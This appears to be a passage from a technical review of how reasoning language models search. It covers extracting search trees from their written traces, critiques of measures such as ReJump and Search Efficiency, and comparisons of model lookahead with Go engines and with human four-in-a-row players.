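The experiment shows that the amount of checking changes with the budget, which counts against the idea that a reasoning model writes "wait" out of a fixed habit. It gives less evidence that the model weighs the benefit of each check, because the model could have learned one style for small numbers in the prompt and another for large ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require finding out which checks disappear first as the budget shrinks. A model that weighed the benefit of each check would first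 drop the ones that rarely change its answer.

Length penalties have also been used beyond small experiments. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) says that the Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model with both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The amount of backtracking that researchers find in a released model's traces may therefore partly reflect a length penalty that the developers chose.

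## Turning written reasoning into a search tree

Shen and colleagues could rebuild their chess models' search trees exactly, because they had designed the traces as trees. Most reasoning models write prose, so researchers have to decide which sentences reach a new state, which earlier state each new one came from, and when the model has returned to an earlier state. Different decisions produce different trees and sometimes lead to different conclusions about how the model searches.

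### Reading traces by eye

In January 2025, Xiang and colleagues read and compared successful traces from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on a single mathematics problem. o1 changed direction abruptly, kept returning to the same points and repeated derivations. Its trace resembled one they had made by running Monte Carlo tree search with an ordinary model, Gemini 1.5, and writing out every step in the order the program took it. R1's trace flowed more smoothly and contained more self-evaluation. Gemini 2.0 seldom backtracked by a few steps and more often started over. In one trace it solved the problem correctly and then solved it again from the beginning.

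Xiang and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had included examples of search in o1's training, but they did not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers a question. Such examples aren't strictly necessary, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to backtrack without being fine-tuned on any. Repetition is weak evidence of tree search, because a model that has lost track of what it has tried will repeat itself too.

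### From a trace to a tree

Later researchers replaced this reading with a procedure. The details vary, but it usually goes like this:

1. Split the trace into steps that each make or check one move.
2. Decide what counts as a state, and note the state that each step reaches.
3. Give every new state a parent, which is the state the model reached it from.
4. Record the order in which the model visits the states, including returns.
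5. Label each jump between states as a calculation, a backtrack or a check.
6. Compare the result with human annotations of the same traces.

Here is an invented trace for the puzzle of making 26 from 3, 5 and 7:

> 5 times 7 is 35, minus 3 is 32. Too big. 5 plus 7 is 12, times 3 is 36. Wait, 12 plus 3 is 15. With the 35 again, taking away 3 leaves 32, still too big. 3 times 7 is 21, plus 5 is 26. Let me check: 21, then 26. Yes.

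If a state is the set of numbers still available, the trace gives the tree below. The numbers in brackets show the order of visits, starting from 0.

```
3, 5, 7  (0, 3, 10)
├── 5 × 7 = 35  (1, 8)
│   └── 35 − 3 = 32  (2, 9)
├── 5 + 7 = 12  (4, 6)
│   ├── 12 × 3 = 36  (5)
│   └── 12 + 3 = 15  (7)
└── 3 × 7 = 21  (11, 13)
    └── 21 + 5 = 26  (12, 14)
```

The tree is two levels deep, with three branches at the first move and at most two at the next. The model backtracks four times, at visits 3, 6, 8 and 10, and makes one wasted revisit, when it works out 32 again. The trace doesn't exactly match either depth-first or best-first search. Depth-first search would have explored every branch under 35 before trying anything else. Best-first search might leave 35 and come back to it, but it would not repeat the same subtraction.

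Counting the word "wait" would find only one of the four backtracks. In other traces it would find too many, because a model can write "Wait, 12 plus 3 is 15, yes" without backtracking. Using a language model as the judge may not solve this. The judge's instructions in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) define backtracking as a change of hypothesis but illustrate it with phrases such as "Wait, that's wrong", so the judge could easily miss a backtrack that the model doesn't announce.

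The number of backtracks also depends on how we define a backtrack. *TsuGO* (2026), which extracts trees from reasoning about Go problems, counts a backtrack only when the model switches to a first move it has already considered. By that rule the trace above has one backtrack, the return to 35. Researchers can compare backtracking rates across models only if they extracted all the trees by the same rules.

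### How accurate the trees are

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *ReJump*, which they presented at ICML 2026. Their program first prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to write out the tree, with a parent for each partial solution. It then gives Gemini both the trace and the tree and prompts it to list the jumps, so a mistake in the tree can carry over into the jumps.

They tested the tool on 82 traces for the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. The extracted trees had an average similarity of 0.943 to the correct ones, where

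$$\text{similarity} = 1-\frac{\text{insertions and deletions needed to match the trees}}{\text{number of nodes in the larger tree}}$$

For a tree with 20 nodes, this amounts to about one missing or extra node. But the test was probably easier than real use. Zeng and colleagues designed the trees first, then asked Gemini to write traces to fit them and had people correct the traces. The same model then extracted the trees from those traces. The similarity score also ignores what the nodes contain.

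Real traces on MATH-500 were harder. Human annotators accepted 81% of the extractions for DeepSeek-R1 and 80% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. With three extractions per trace, at least one was right 90% and 94% of the time, respectively, but this helps only if someone can tell which one. A researcher who runs the tool once per trace can expect an error in about one tree in five. These errors matter less for averages over many traces, unless the judge makes more of them with one model's style than with another's.

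*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge for traces about four-in-a-row. The judge's instructions were developed on one set of human-annotated traces and tested on another. This guards against instructions that work only on the examples used to write them.

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), which introduced another method of turning traces into trees, acknowledges that structure alone can't reveal errors of meaning. Even a perfectly extracted tree would have had the same shape if the model in the example had written that 35 minus 3 is 31.

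### Similar accuracy, different searches

Zeng and colleagues calculate six measures from each tree and its jumps. They count a derived solution each time the reasoning reaches an end point by calculation. The example has five: 32, 36, 15, 32 again and 26.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | Number of different end points | 4 |
| Jump distance | Average number of links between one derived solution and the next | 3.5 |
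| Success rate | Share of derived solutions that are correct | 20% |
| Verification rate | Share of all jumps that are checks | 14% |
| Overthinking rate | Share of derived solutions after the first correct one | 0% |
| Forgetting rate | Share of traces that derive the same end point twice | This trace counts |

Jump distance is the measure most closely tied to search order. Going from 36 to 15 takes two links because both follow from 12, while going from 32 to 36 takes four. Jumps are longer when a solver keeps changing its approach than when it tries small variations.

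DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy on the Game of 24, at 94% and 97%, but they searched differently. R1 tried more solutions and made longer jumps between them, while Grok tried fewer and got a larger share of them right.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the six measures whether a response was correct. On MATH-500, it relied almost entirely on the success rate. This is close to circular, because many of these traces contain only one or two solutions, and the share that are correct nearly reveals whether the response is correct. The Game of 24 result is more informative because jump distance mattered most there. Choosing the response with the longest jumps out of three gave QwQ-32B an accuracy of 82%, compared with 76% for a majority vote.

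On the Game of 24, the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 reached 73% with step-by-step prompting, while the reasoning model R1 reached 98% in the same experiment. Their success rates per derived solution were similar, so R1 gained mainly by trying more solutions, and more varied ones, within a single trace. This strategy suits the Game of 24 because a model can easily recognise a right answer. Greater variety within a trace is also compatible with the loss of variety between responses that Yue and colleagues found.

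Distilling R1 into a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters raised the similarity of the model's jumps to R1's from 0.771 to 0.878 on MATH-500, but the similarity of its trees rose only from 0.715 to 0.728. The model seems to have learned when to calculate, check and backtrack more than how to divide up a problem. Merely showing other models examples of R1's traces also made their jumps more like R1's. Their trees showed no clear trend and their accuracy did not consistently improve, so imitating R1's jumps does not necessarily make a model more accurate.

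Reinforcement learning raised success rates on both tasks, but it made jumps longer for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the Game of 24 and shorter for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training adapts the search to the task. That is plausible, but the models also differed in size, so training each model on both tasks would have been a stronger test.

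### Wandering and systematic exploration

A different approach is to compare a trace with what a good search should look like. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

- **Validity:** every move is one that the problem allows.
- **Effectiveness:** the exploration reaches at least one solution.
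- **Necessity:** every state helps to reach a solution or to rule out an alternative.

The invented trace fails on necessity because the second 32 rules out nothing new. The definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "systematic", since even a flawless depth-first search fails on effectiveness if it runs out of time before finding a solution. Validity also depends on which moves the researcher allows, because best-first search often jumps between distant branches.

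Lu and colleagues did not need a judge because they told models to write their reasoning in a fixed format, which a program could compare with the correct procedure. A drawback is that an unfamiliar format may itself cause mistakes. They used eight tasks, such as counting elements, factorising numbers and playing the Game of 24, and sorted the failures into three classes.

Invalid explorations break the rules, skip part of the search space or return to the wrong place. Unnecessary explorations repeat earlier work. For instance, given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19. QwQ-32B repeated a loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Evaluation errors include wrong arithmetic, reasoning from an outdated state, and conclusions that contradict the trace.

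#### The argument from depth

Lu and colleagues argue that wandering can go unnoticed on easy problems and then cause a sudden collapse. They imagine a binary tree of depth d with m solutions among its end points. At each decision, the solver has a fixed chance of omitting a branch and everything below it. If q is the chance of not doing so, they calculate the probability of success as

$$p = 1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

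With q = 0.95, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

A benchmark of problems with ten solutions and a depth of up to 20 would make this solver look almost perfect. The warning is valid, but the numbers depend on several assumptions.

Solutions in a tree share their early decisions, but the formula treats the ten solutions as independent. If all ten sat close together in a tree of depth 20, they could share 16 decisions, and omitting any one of them would lose all ten solutions. The chance of success would then be below 50% instead of 99%.

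Other assumptions make the solver look worse than it has to be. If it chooses at random which of the two branches to omit, it loses the branch leading to a particular solution only half the time. Its chance of finding a single solution at depth 50 would then be 29% instead of 8%. A solver with good judgement would do better still, because it would mostly omit branches that lead nowhere. If it kept the right branch 99.9% of the time, it would succeed 95% of the time at depth 50. Its success rate would still fall exponentially with depth, but too slowly to matter much at depth 50.

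Revisits can also help. If the solver returns to every decision once, with an independent 5% chance of omitting the branch again, it loses the branch only 0.25% of the time, and success at depth 50 rises from 8% to 88%. Some of the repetition that Lu and colleagues count as a failure could therefore be useful to an unreliable solver, as long as the second attempt isn't a copy of the first.

Copies do occur, and they break the assumption that omissions are independent. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from a variant of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The model's reasoning is valid at first, but then it begins to suspect that the problem is impossible and keeps repeating the same two sentences. After a few repetitions, another is much more likely than a fixed error rate would suggest. *LEAD*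 (2026) has an experimental design that suits a test of this dependence. In one condition, the model works through a puzzle with its whole history in view. In another, it sees only the current state and makes one move at a time, which is closer to what the formula assumes.

#### Do newer models still wander?

Lu and colleagues' main experiment asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. This doesn't test the formula directly, because the formula is about finding any one solution. Long lists are also difficult for reasons unrelated to search. Seven different items have 5,040 orderings, which would take about 50,000 tokens to list at ten tokens each, but the models that the researchers ran themselves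 were limited to 32,768.

All six models date from early 2025 or before. Later papers report some of the same failures. *Circular Reasoning* describes loops, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports failures as puzzles grow, based on tests of nine puzzle types with models that included GPT-5 Pro. Neither paper repeats Lu and colleagues' audit on the strongest models of late 2026, so their claim that reasoning models are wanderers is best read as a finding about an earlier generation.

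*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, identifies six main patterns in their traces on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. These include systematic search, recognising an analogy, and planning strategically much as a person would. A single model can therefore use several procedures, and asking which algorithm it runs may make sense only for part of a trace. At high reasoning effort, both the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions solved about 95% of the problems, but this accuracy needn't come from search, because the Tower of Hanoi has a well-known recursive solution.

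The study also tested whether the model's checks mattered by correcting ones it had got wrong and corrupting ones it had got right during strategic planning. Both changes affected the accuracy of the final answer. The researchers then traced the checking to a small number of "experts", parts of the network that process only some of the tokens, and used the output of these experts to make the model check its work. A label such as "verification" in an extracted tree can therefore correspond to something the model uses, at least in this task.

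### Steps the model does not write down

An extracted tree includes only the states written in the trace. If a model silently rules out 35 and writes "3 times 7 is 21, plus 5 is 26", its tree has a single branch, just as it would if the model had guessed correctly the first time. Qin and colleagues' small models could in fact look a step ahead without writing it down.

The traces of the strongest models are particularly hard to interpret. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on competition mathematics branches much less than that of three other recent models, but reaches a similar depth and often leaves out routine steps. The narrower trees might mean that Astra considers fewer alternatives, or that it rejects more of them without writing them down.

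Asking a model to fill in the missing steps is unreliable. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes models trained to solve tasks such as sorting lists and choosing chess moves in a single pass through the network, with no written reasoning. The models had difficulty explaining their choices when asked. These were specially trained models, but the result suggests that an explanation given afterwards can be a poor guide to the search.

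### Problems with no agreed states

The Game of 24 and the Tower of Hanoi have clear states. But in a proof, one reader might treat a change of variables as a new state and another as a detail of the same step. Zeng and colleagues had to write a separate definition of a partial solution for each task. It is unclear what the states would be for a question such as why a friend is slow to answer messages.

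Another approach labels what the model is doing without building a search tree. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) labels 28 elements of reasoning, including backtracking, verification and self-awareness. GPT-4.1 scored each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The dataset has about 192,000 traces from 18 models. For a direct comparison with people, 15 of the models and a group of online participants worked on the same 30 problems. The participants thought aloud, producing 1,346 traces.

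An earlier version of the study had only 54 human traces. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported, based on that version, that people used more abstraction and more metacognition (awareness and control of their own thinking) than models. But in the larger comparison, 25 of the 28 elements, including abstraction, were more common in the models' traces after an adjustment for length. Backtracking scored 0.30 for models and 0.22 for people. Self-awareness and awareness of context were slightly more common in people.

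The averages imply that about 38% of the human traces ended in a correct answer, compared with about 80% of the model traces, so part of the difference between people and models comes from comparing failed traces with successful ones. Among correct traces, models scored slightly higher than people even on self-awareness, 0.87 to 0.82. People also leave out steps they find easy when they speak, which lowers their scores. For problems with no checkable answer, GPT-4.1 judged correctness against a response written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have favoured the models.

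Models' correct traces scored 0.79 for verification and 0.34 for backtracking, while their incorrect traces scored 0.21 and 0.13. People backtracked about equally often in both. Models also checked less on open-ended problems, where there is less to check, so the difference in verification doesn't show that more checking would have rescued their failed attempts. Logical coherence fell from 1.81 to 1.02 when people failed but by only 0.18 when models did, so a model's failed reasoning usually still looked orderly.

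## Board games: model search compared with engines and human players

The rules of a board game define every state and legal move, so a program can check each line of play that a trace describes. Engines can evaluate moves, and in a small game a long enough search can establish how most positions end with best play from both sides. Lookahead has a clear purpose in these games because the value of a move depends on the opponent's best reply.

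In 2026, one research group compared language models with Go engines, and another compared them with people playing four-in-a-row. The models in both studies are weaker than the best models of late 2026. The four-in-a-row study is more important for this subject because it addresses whether a model uses the future moves it writes out to choose its own move, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

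### Go problems with four candidates or none

In *TsuGO*, Shunwen Bai and others tested models on 600 Go life-and-death problems, 200 at each of three levels of difficulty. In such a problem, the player has to find the move that saves or captures a group of stones in one part of the board. A response counted as correct if its first move was right. In one setting, the prompt listed four candidate moves, the right one and three plausible mistakes close to it. In the other, the model had to find its own candidates.

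Bai and colleagues converted each response into a search tree and scored the tree with a measure they call Search Efficiency:

$$\text{SearchE} = 100\,\big[\,0.5\,(1-W) + 0.3\,F + 0.2\,(1-R)\,\big]$$

W is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves. F is 1 if the model examines the correct move first and 0 otherwise. R is the number of candidates the model examines before the correct one, divided by the total it examines, and is 1 if the correct move never appears.

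Suppose a model examines four candidate moves, reaches the correct one second and gives it 6 of the tree's 20 nodes. Then W is 0.7, F is 0 and R is 0.25, for a score of 30. If it had examined the correct move first and divided the nodes the same way, it would have scored 65.

The accuracies of three of the nine language models and both engines were as follows:

| First move correct (%) | Easy, four candidates | Easy, none | Medium, four candidates | Medium, none | Hard, four candidates | Hard, none |
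|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 32.3 | 17.0 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 11.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33.0 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 1.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| KataGo | 97.0 | 49.0 | 75.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 43.0 |

The Monte Carlo program has no learned knowledge of Go, so it gives every move equal weight until its rollouts favor some over others. KataGo also builds a tree, but it uses a neural network to propose moves and evaluate the resulting positions. The Monte Carlo program had a limit of 200 playouts per problem, and KataGo had a limit of 200 position visits.

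Guessing among the four candidates would score 25%, and on the medium problems the eight language models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 22% and 29%. Their Search Efficiency was also no better than chance. It ranged from 30.1 to 34.3 on the medium and hard problems, while a solver that took the four candidates in random order and gave each the same attention would average 32.5. Their search therefore shows little organisation. Gemini's Search Efficiency was somewhat better, at 37.3 on the medium problems and 36.5 on the hard ones, but its trees come from summaries of its reasoning.

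Without the list of candidates, most models still found some of the right moves, while the Monte Carlo program found almost none, so the models must have some knowledge of where to look. KataGo also lost half its accuracy on the easy problems, probably because it plays to win the whole game, and on a mostly empty board the best move may be far from the fight in the problem.

#### How each divides its effort

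Bai and colleagues tracked the share of effort that went to the correct move during each search. KataGo settled on a preference early and put much more of its effort into the correct move, especially on the easy and medium problems. The Monte Carlo program also settled early, but with four candidates it gave the correct move only about a quarter of its effort, the same as an even split. The language models' effort was more scattered, and the correct move's share rose and fell throughout the trace.

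The models also searched to about the same depth whatever the problem required. Without a list of candidates, Kimi-K2.5's trees averaged about five levels at every difficulty. One of those levels is the verdict that ends a branch, so the model looked about four moves ahead. The reference solutions average 2.8 moves for easy problems and 11.9 for hard ones.

Some of this may come from misreading the board. In an additional test, Bai and colleagues gave each model ten problems in their original form and again with the board rotated by 180 degrees. The solution rotates with the board, but the models gave the matching answer only 60% of the time. When the colours of the stones were swapped, which also leaves the problem unchanged, the answers matched 78% of the time. The models answered without writing out their reasoning in this test, so the figures may overstate the difficulty they have in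 longer traces. However, Bai and colleagues also found failed traces in which a model lost track of coordinates or captured stones. Such errors can lead to a bad move even when the search is sensible.

#### A correlation that is partly built in

Search Efficiency correlated with accuracy at 0.91 across the language models' results. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that Search Efficiency measures reasoning better than accuracy per token does. But much of the correlation follows from the definition, because the formula rewards attention to the correct move. A trace that never mentions that move scores zero, and its answer is almost certainly wrong. A response that mentions only the correct move scores 100, whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

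Search Efficiency and accuracy are even closer for KataGo, whose answer is the move with the most visits, so W is the share of visits that went to other moves. With four candidates, KataGo's Search Efficiency was 96.9, 73.9 and 57.0 at the three levels, within about a point of its accuracy. Bai and colleagues tried other weights for the three terms and still found correlations of about 0.87 or more, but all three terms depend on knowing the answer. A correlation with accuracy would mean more if the measure did not depend on the answer and recorded, for example, how soon a model drops a candidate after finding a reply that refutes it.

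The search budgets also differ. In 200 playouts, the Monte Carlo program built trees of about 7,000 to 11,000 nodes. Without candidate moves, Kimi-K2.5 wrote around 30,000 tokens on a problem and its trees had about 25 nodes. KataGo's 200 visits draw on far more knowledge of Go than 200 random playouts, because each visit uses a network that has learned from a great many games. The appendix also lists 300 problems for the engines and 600 for the models. Bai and colleagues place language models between blind and guided search, which is a fair summary of the scores when no candidates are supplied. With four candidates on the medium problems, however, the blind search beat eight of the nine models.

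### How people plan at four-in-a-row

Comparing models with people raises a different difficulty, because people don't normally write down the moves they consider. According to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly infer human planning by fitting a computational model to people's choices. One of the most detailed models of this kind comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which studied a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins.

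Their model of a human player evaluates a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line with room to make four. It then builds a tree by best-first search. At each step it follows the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both sides, adds possible next moves at the end of that sequence, discards the poor ones and updates the values. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to the values and sometimes overlooks a pattern.

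The model predicted 40.8% of people's moves in games it had not been fitted to, which is well above chance on a board with up to 36 empty squares. Its predictions got worse when van Opheusden and colleagues removed the tree search. The squares it visited while searching also correlated with where people looked, at 0.54 on average.

Planning depth, the length of the best sequence in the fitted model's tree, measures how far ahead someone plans. It was between 4 and 6 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Over five sessions of practice, planning depth rose by about one ply, and participants gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Deeper planning accounted for roughly 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46.

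### Language models at the same game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Sixing Chen and others had 27 language models play this game against one another. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Complete traces were available for only 14 of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The analysis used 9,696 traces from these models.

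Chen and colleagues compared the trees GPT-5 extracted from 140 traces with human annotations. Three quarters of the trees matched exactly, and the deepest level matched in 98.6%. At greater depths, GPT-5 missed more nodes but also added more spurious ones, so the errors roughly cancelled out in the node counts.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. The cleanest comparison is within GPT-OSS-120B, which searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. Depth did not seem to be the reason. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across models, with a range from 1.00 to 3.48. When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from both depth and breadth, only breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, was a significant predictor. Such a regression can't separate the two very reliably, because it covers only 14 models and depth and breadth tend to rise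 together. But Shen and colleagues' chess models also improved during reinforcement learning while their search grew wider and hardly deeper.

### Four ways to use a search tree

A tree shows which moves a model wrote about but not how it chose among them. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote four rules for choosing a move and compared how well each rule predicted the language models' moves. All four rules use the same heuristic, adapted from the human model:

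$$h(s)=w_0\,(c_{\text{own}}-c_{\text{opp}})+\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,(C_{\text{own}}\,n_{i,\text{own}}-C_{\text{opp}}\,n_{i,\text{opp}})$$

Here c measures how close a player's pieces are to the centre, n_i counts that player's patterns of type i, and the weights w come from fitting the rule to a model's moves. The rule multiplies the patterns of whichever player moves next by a factor C, and the other player's by 1, because three in a row is worth more to a player who can complete it immediately.

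Suppose a trace considers two moves, A and B, and mentions three possible replies. The values of h might be:

```
Current position
├── A: 3
│   ├── reply a: −1
│   └── reply b: 2
└── B: 2
    └── reply c: 1
```

**The full-tree rule** evaluates only the ends of the branches and passes the values upward by minimax. A position takes the highest value below it on the player's turn and the lowest on the opponent's turn, because the opponent will choose what is worst for the player. A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, so B is the better choice under this rule.

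**The myopic rule** evaluates the position right after each first move and ignores the replies. A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, so the rule ranks A higher.

**The discount rule** mixes the two. If γ is the weight on deeper positions, a position before the opponent's turn is worth

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\min_{s'}V(s')$$

A is then worth 3 − 4γ and B 2 − γ, so the preference switches from A to B when γ rises above one third. A weight of 0 gives the myopic rule, and a weight of 1 the full-tree rule.

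**The no-tree rule** applies h to every legal move, regardless of the trace. If a move the trace never mentions leads to a position worth 4, this rule prefers that move.

In the example, after a softmax, the myopic rule gives move A a probability of 73% and the full-tree rule gives it 12%. If the language model plays A, the myopic rule predicted the move better.

### The myopic rule wins

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules correctly predicted the model's move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the discount rule, the fitted weight on deeper positions was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues predicted people's moves better when they included tree search.

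All three rules that used the trace did better than the no-tree rule, so the list of candidate moves helps predict the model's choice. The list was most informative for models that considered only a few moves, which may make most of their decision when they select which moves to mention.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their fitting method could tell the two rules apart. They generated artificial choices from each rule, fitted both rules to them and recovered the right one for 12 of the 13 models. This is reassuring if a language model uses one of the two rules, but the test doesn't show what the method would find if the model used its lookahead in some other way.

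#### A handicap for the full-tree rule

One reason for caution is that the full-tree rule compares branches that end at different depths. If the trace in the example had mentioned no replies to A, the rule would value A at 3. Adding only reply b would lower that value to 2, because the position would then include another of the opponent's pieces. A move can therefore lose value just because the trace includes a reply to it. If a language model analyzes its preferred move most, the rule will tend to underrate that move. The factor C can offset some of this effect, but not necessarily all of it.

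The way the judge extracted the trees may add to the problem. It was instructed to include both the replies the model simulated and the squares the model named as part of a threat. If the model writes that the opponent threatens to use columns 6, 7 and 8 of a row, the tree gets three separate replies. The full-tree rule then treats each square as a possible next move for the opponent and values the candidate by the worst of them, although the trace contains no analysis of the resulting positions.

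The trees that van Opheusden and colleagues' fitted model attributes to people don't have these defects, because the model generates every legal move at each position it expands and discards only those it rates poorly. So the poor performance of the full-tree rule shows that language models don't apply minimax to the fragments they write down, but their lookahead may still influence which move they choose.

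#### What the heuristic already sees

The heuristic might also be unsuitable for language models, since it was designed for people. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns that counted every mixture of pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models on the main measure of fit, but some models no longer had a weight close to zero on deeper positions. The weight was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example above, a weight of 0.44 would reverse the choice between A and B. For at least these three models, the conclusion that deeper positions have no influence therefore depends partly on the heuristic.

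*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes even the human version as informative but open to refinement, and uses neural networks to estimate how well any model could predict people's moves.

The word "myopic" can also mislead, because the patterns contain some information about the future. If the opponent has three in a row with the fourth square empty after the player's move, the opponent can win on the next turn. A rule that avoids such positions does what a two-ply search would do, without examining any reply. The fitted values of C, the extra weight that the myopic rule gives to the opponent's threats, are consistent with this reading, since the language models with a higher C won more of their games. The stronger models may recognise dangerous patterns directly, which would make much of the written lookahead unnecessary in a game with such short tactics.

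### Deleting branches from the trace

Fitting rules to choices is indirect, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the first move it discussed and the depth of every future move it mentioned. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave the remaining trace back to the reasoning model and had it answer without further reasoning.

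They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so the model couldn't just repeat it. On its own, this changed the move in no more than 2.1% of turns. The other edits had these effects:

| Moves changed (%) | Chosen move's branch | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch deleted | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| First-level paragraphs restored | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
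| Second-level paragraphs restored too | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

In tests on three models, deleting the chosen move's branch from the trace often changed the decision, whereas deleting the largest branch for another move hardly ever did. The trace therefore affects which move the model chooses. But restoring only the paragraphs that mention first moves, without any replies, was nearly enough to restore the original choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect on the decision.

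The models also kept their original move surprisingly often after the whole branch was removed, in about 40% to 68% of turns. In many positions, the board and the opening paragraphs of the trace may have been enough to determine the move. For example, if the opening paragraphs include the fact that the opponent has three in a row, the model can choose the necessary block without a branch about it.

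### Could the shallow paragraphs carry the result?

The restored paragraphs might contain the outcome of the deeper search. Chen and colleagues chose which paragraphs to restore based on the moves each one mentions, not its claims about them. Suppose the model examines several replies to a move at row 2, column 4, and then writes, "So (2,4) holds up against every block and is the strongest option." This sentence mentions only a first move, so it could be restored with the first-level paragraphs even if the model based it on what it found three plies down.

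The edit comes too late to undo that influence. In the 3-5-7 puzzle, a solver might work through both branches and then write, "So start with 3 × 7." If someone deleted the calculations but kept that sentence, the solver would still start with 3 × 7, even though the calculations had influenced that choice. The deletion test does show that the models seldom need to reread their deep lines when they answer.

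Restoring a paragraph also restores the name of the move. Once the chosen branch is removed, the remaining trace may discuss several moves in detail but never propose the one the model originally played. Adding a sentence that only names that move as an option might recover some of the original choices. Without this control, one can't tell how much of the recovery comes from the evaluation of the move and how much from the mention of it.

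The last row of the table is a weaker test of deep search than it seems, because it adds only paragraphs whose simulated moves are all replies by the opponent. A paragraph such as "If I play here, they block there, and then I win on the other side" mixes moves from three levels, so both restored conditions exclude it. Most connected lookahead probably takes this form. Even without such paragraphs, the models chose the same move more than 95% of the time, which still supports Chen and colleagues on one point.

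Averaging over all turns may obscure the effect of depth on the turns where it matters. In most positions, good shallow and deep evaluations should recommend the same move, so deleting deep lines should change nothing. The 512 turns on which only the full-tree rule predicted the right move would be better to test. If the models use deep lookahead at all, removing it from those turns should change more decisions than removing it elsewhere. Another test would be to cut the trace before the verdict, delete the deep line and let the model continue. A different verdict would show that the line had affected what followed.

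### Whether the human depth is comparable

The figures of 1.78 plies for language models and 4 to 6 for people are not directly comparable. The language-model figure is the depth of the deepest line a model wrote down, while the human figure is the length of the best line in a search tree that van Opheusden and colleagues inferred from people's choices. A language model may look ahead without writing it down, and the model fitted to a person's choices may search further than the person does.

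Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of planning depth are higher than participants reported and higher than earlier studies found. Their model stops searching at random, so the search often continues after the choice is settled. When they added a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. They also think that people plan the first few moves concretely and later ones only loosely. The finding that depth increases with practice is more secure than the depth estimates, because it held under a range of stopping rules.

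The comparison also depends on which people the models are compared with. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play 40 unfamiliar games, most of them variations on getting several pieces in a row, as well as tic-tac-toe. No one played the same game more than once. A model that looked one move ahead predicted their moves better than an expert model that searched about five plies deep. Deeper search predicted moves about as well only late in the games.

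Yet van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a planning depth of about five plies even in their participants' first session. Experience may explain some of that difference, since their participants played many games in a session. But Collins and colleagues' one-step model also evaluates positions differently. A good evaluation can substitute for lookahead, so any estimate of depth depends on the evaluation used with it.

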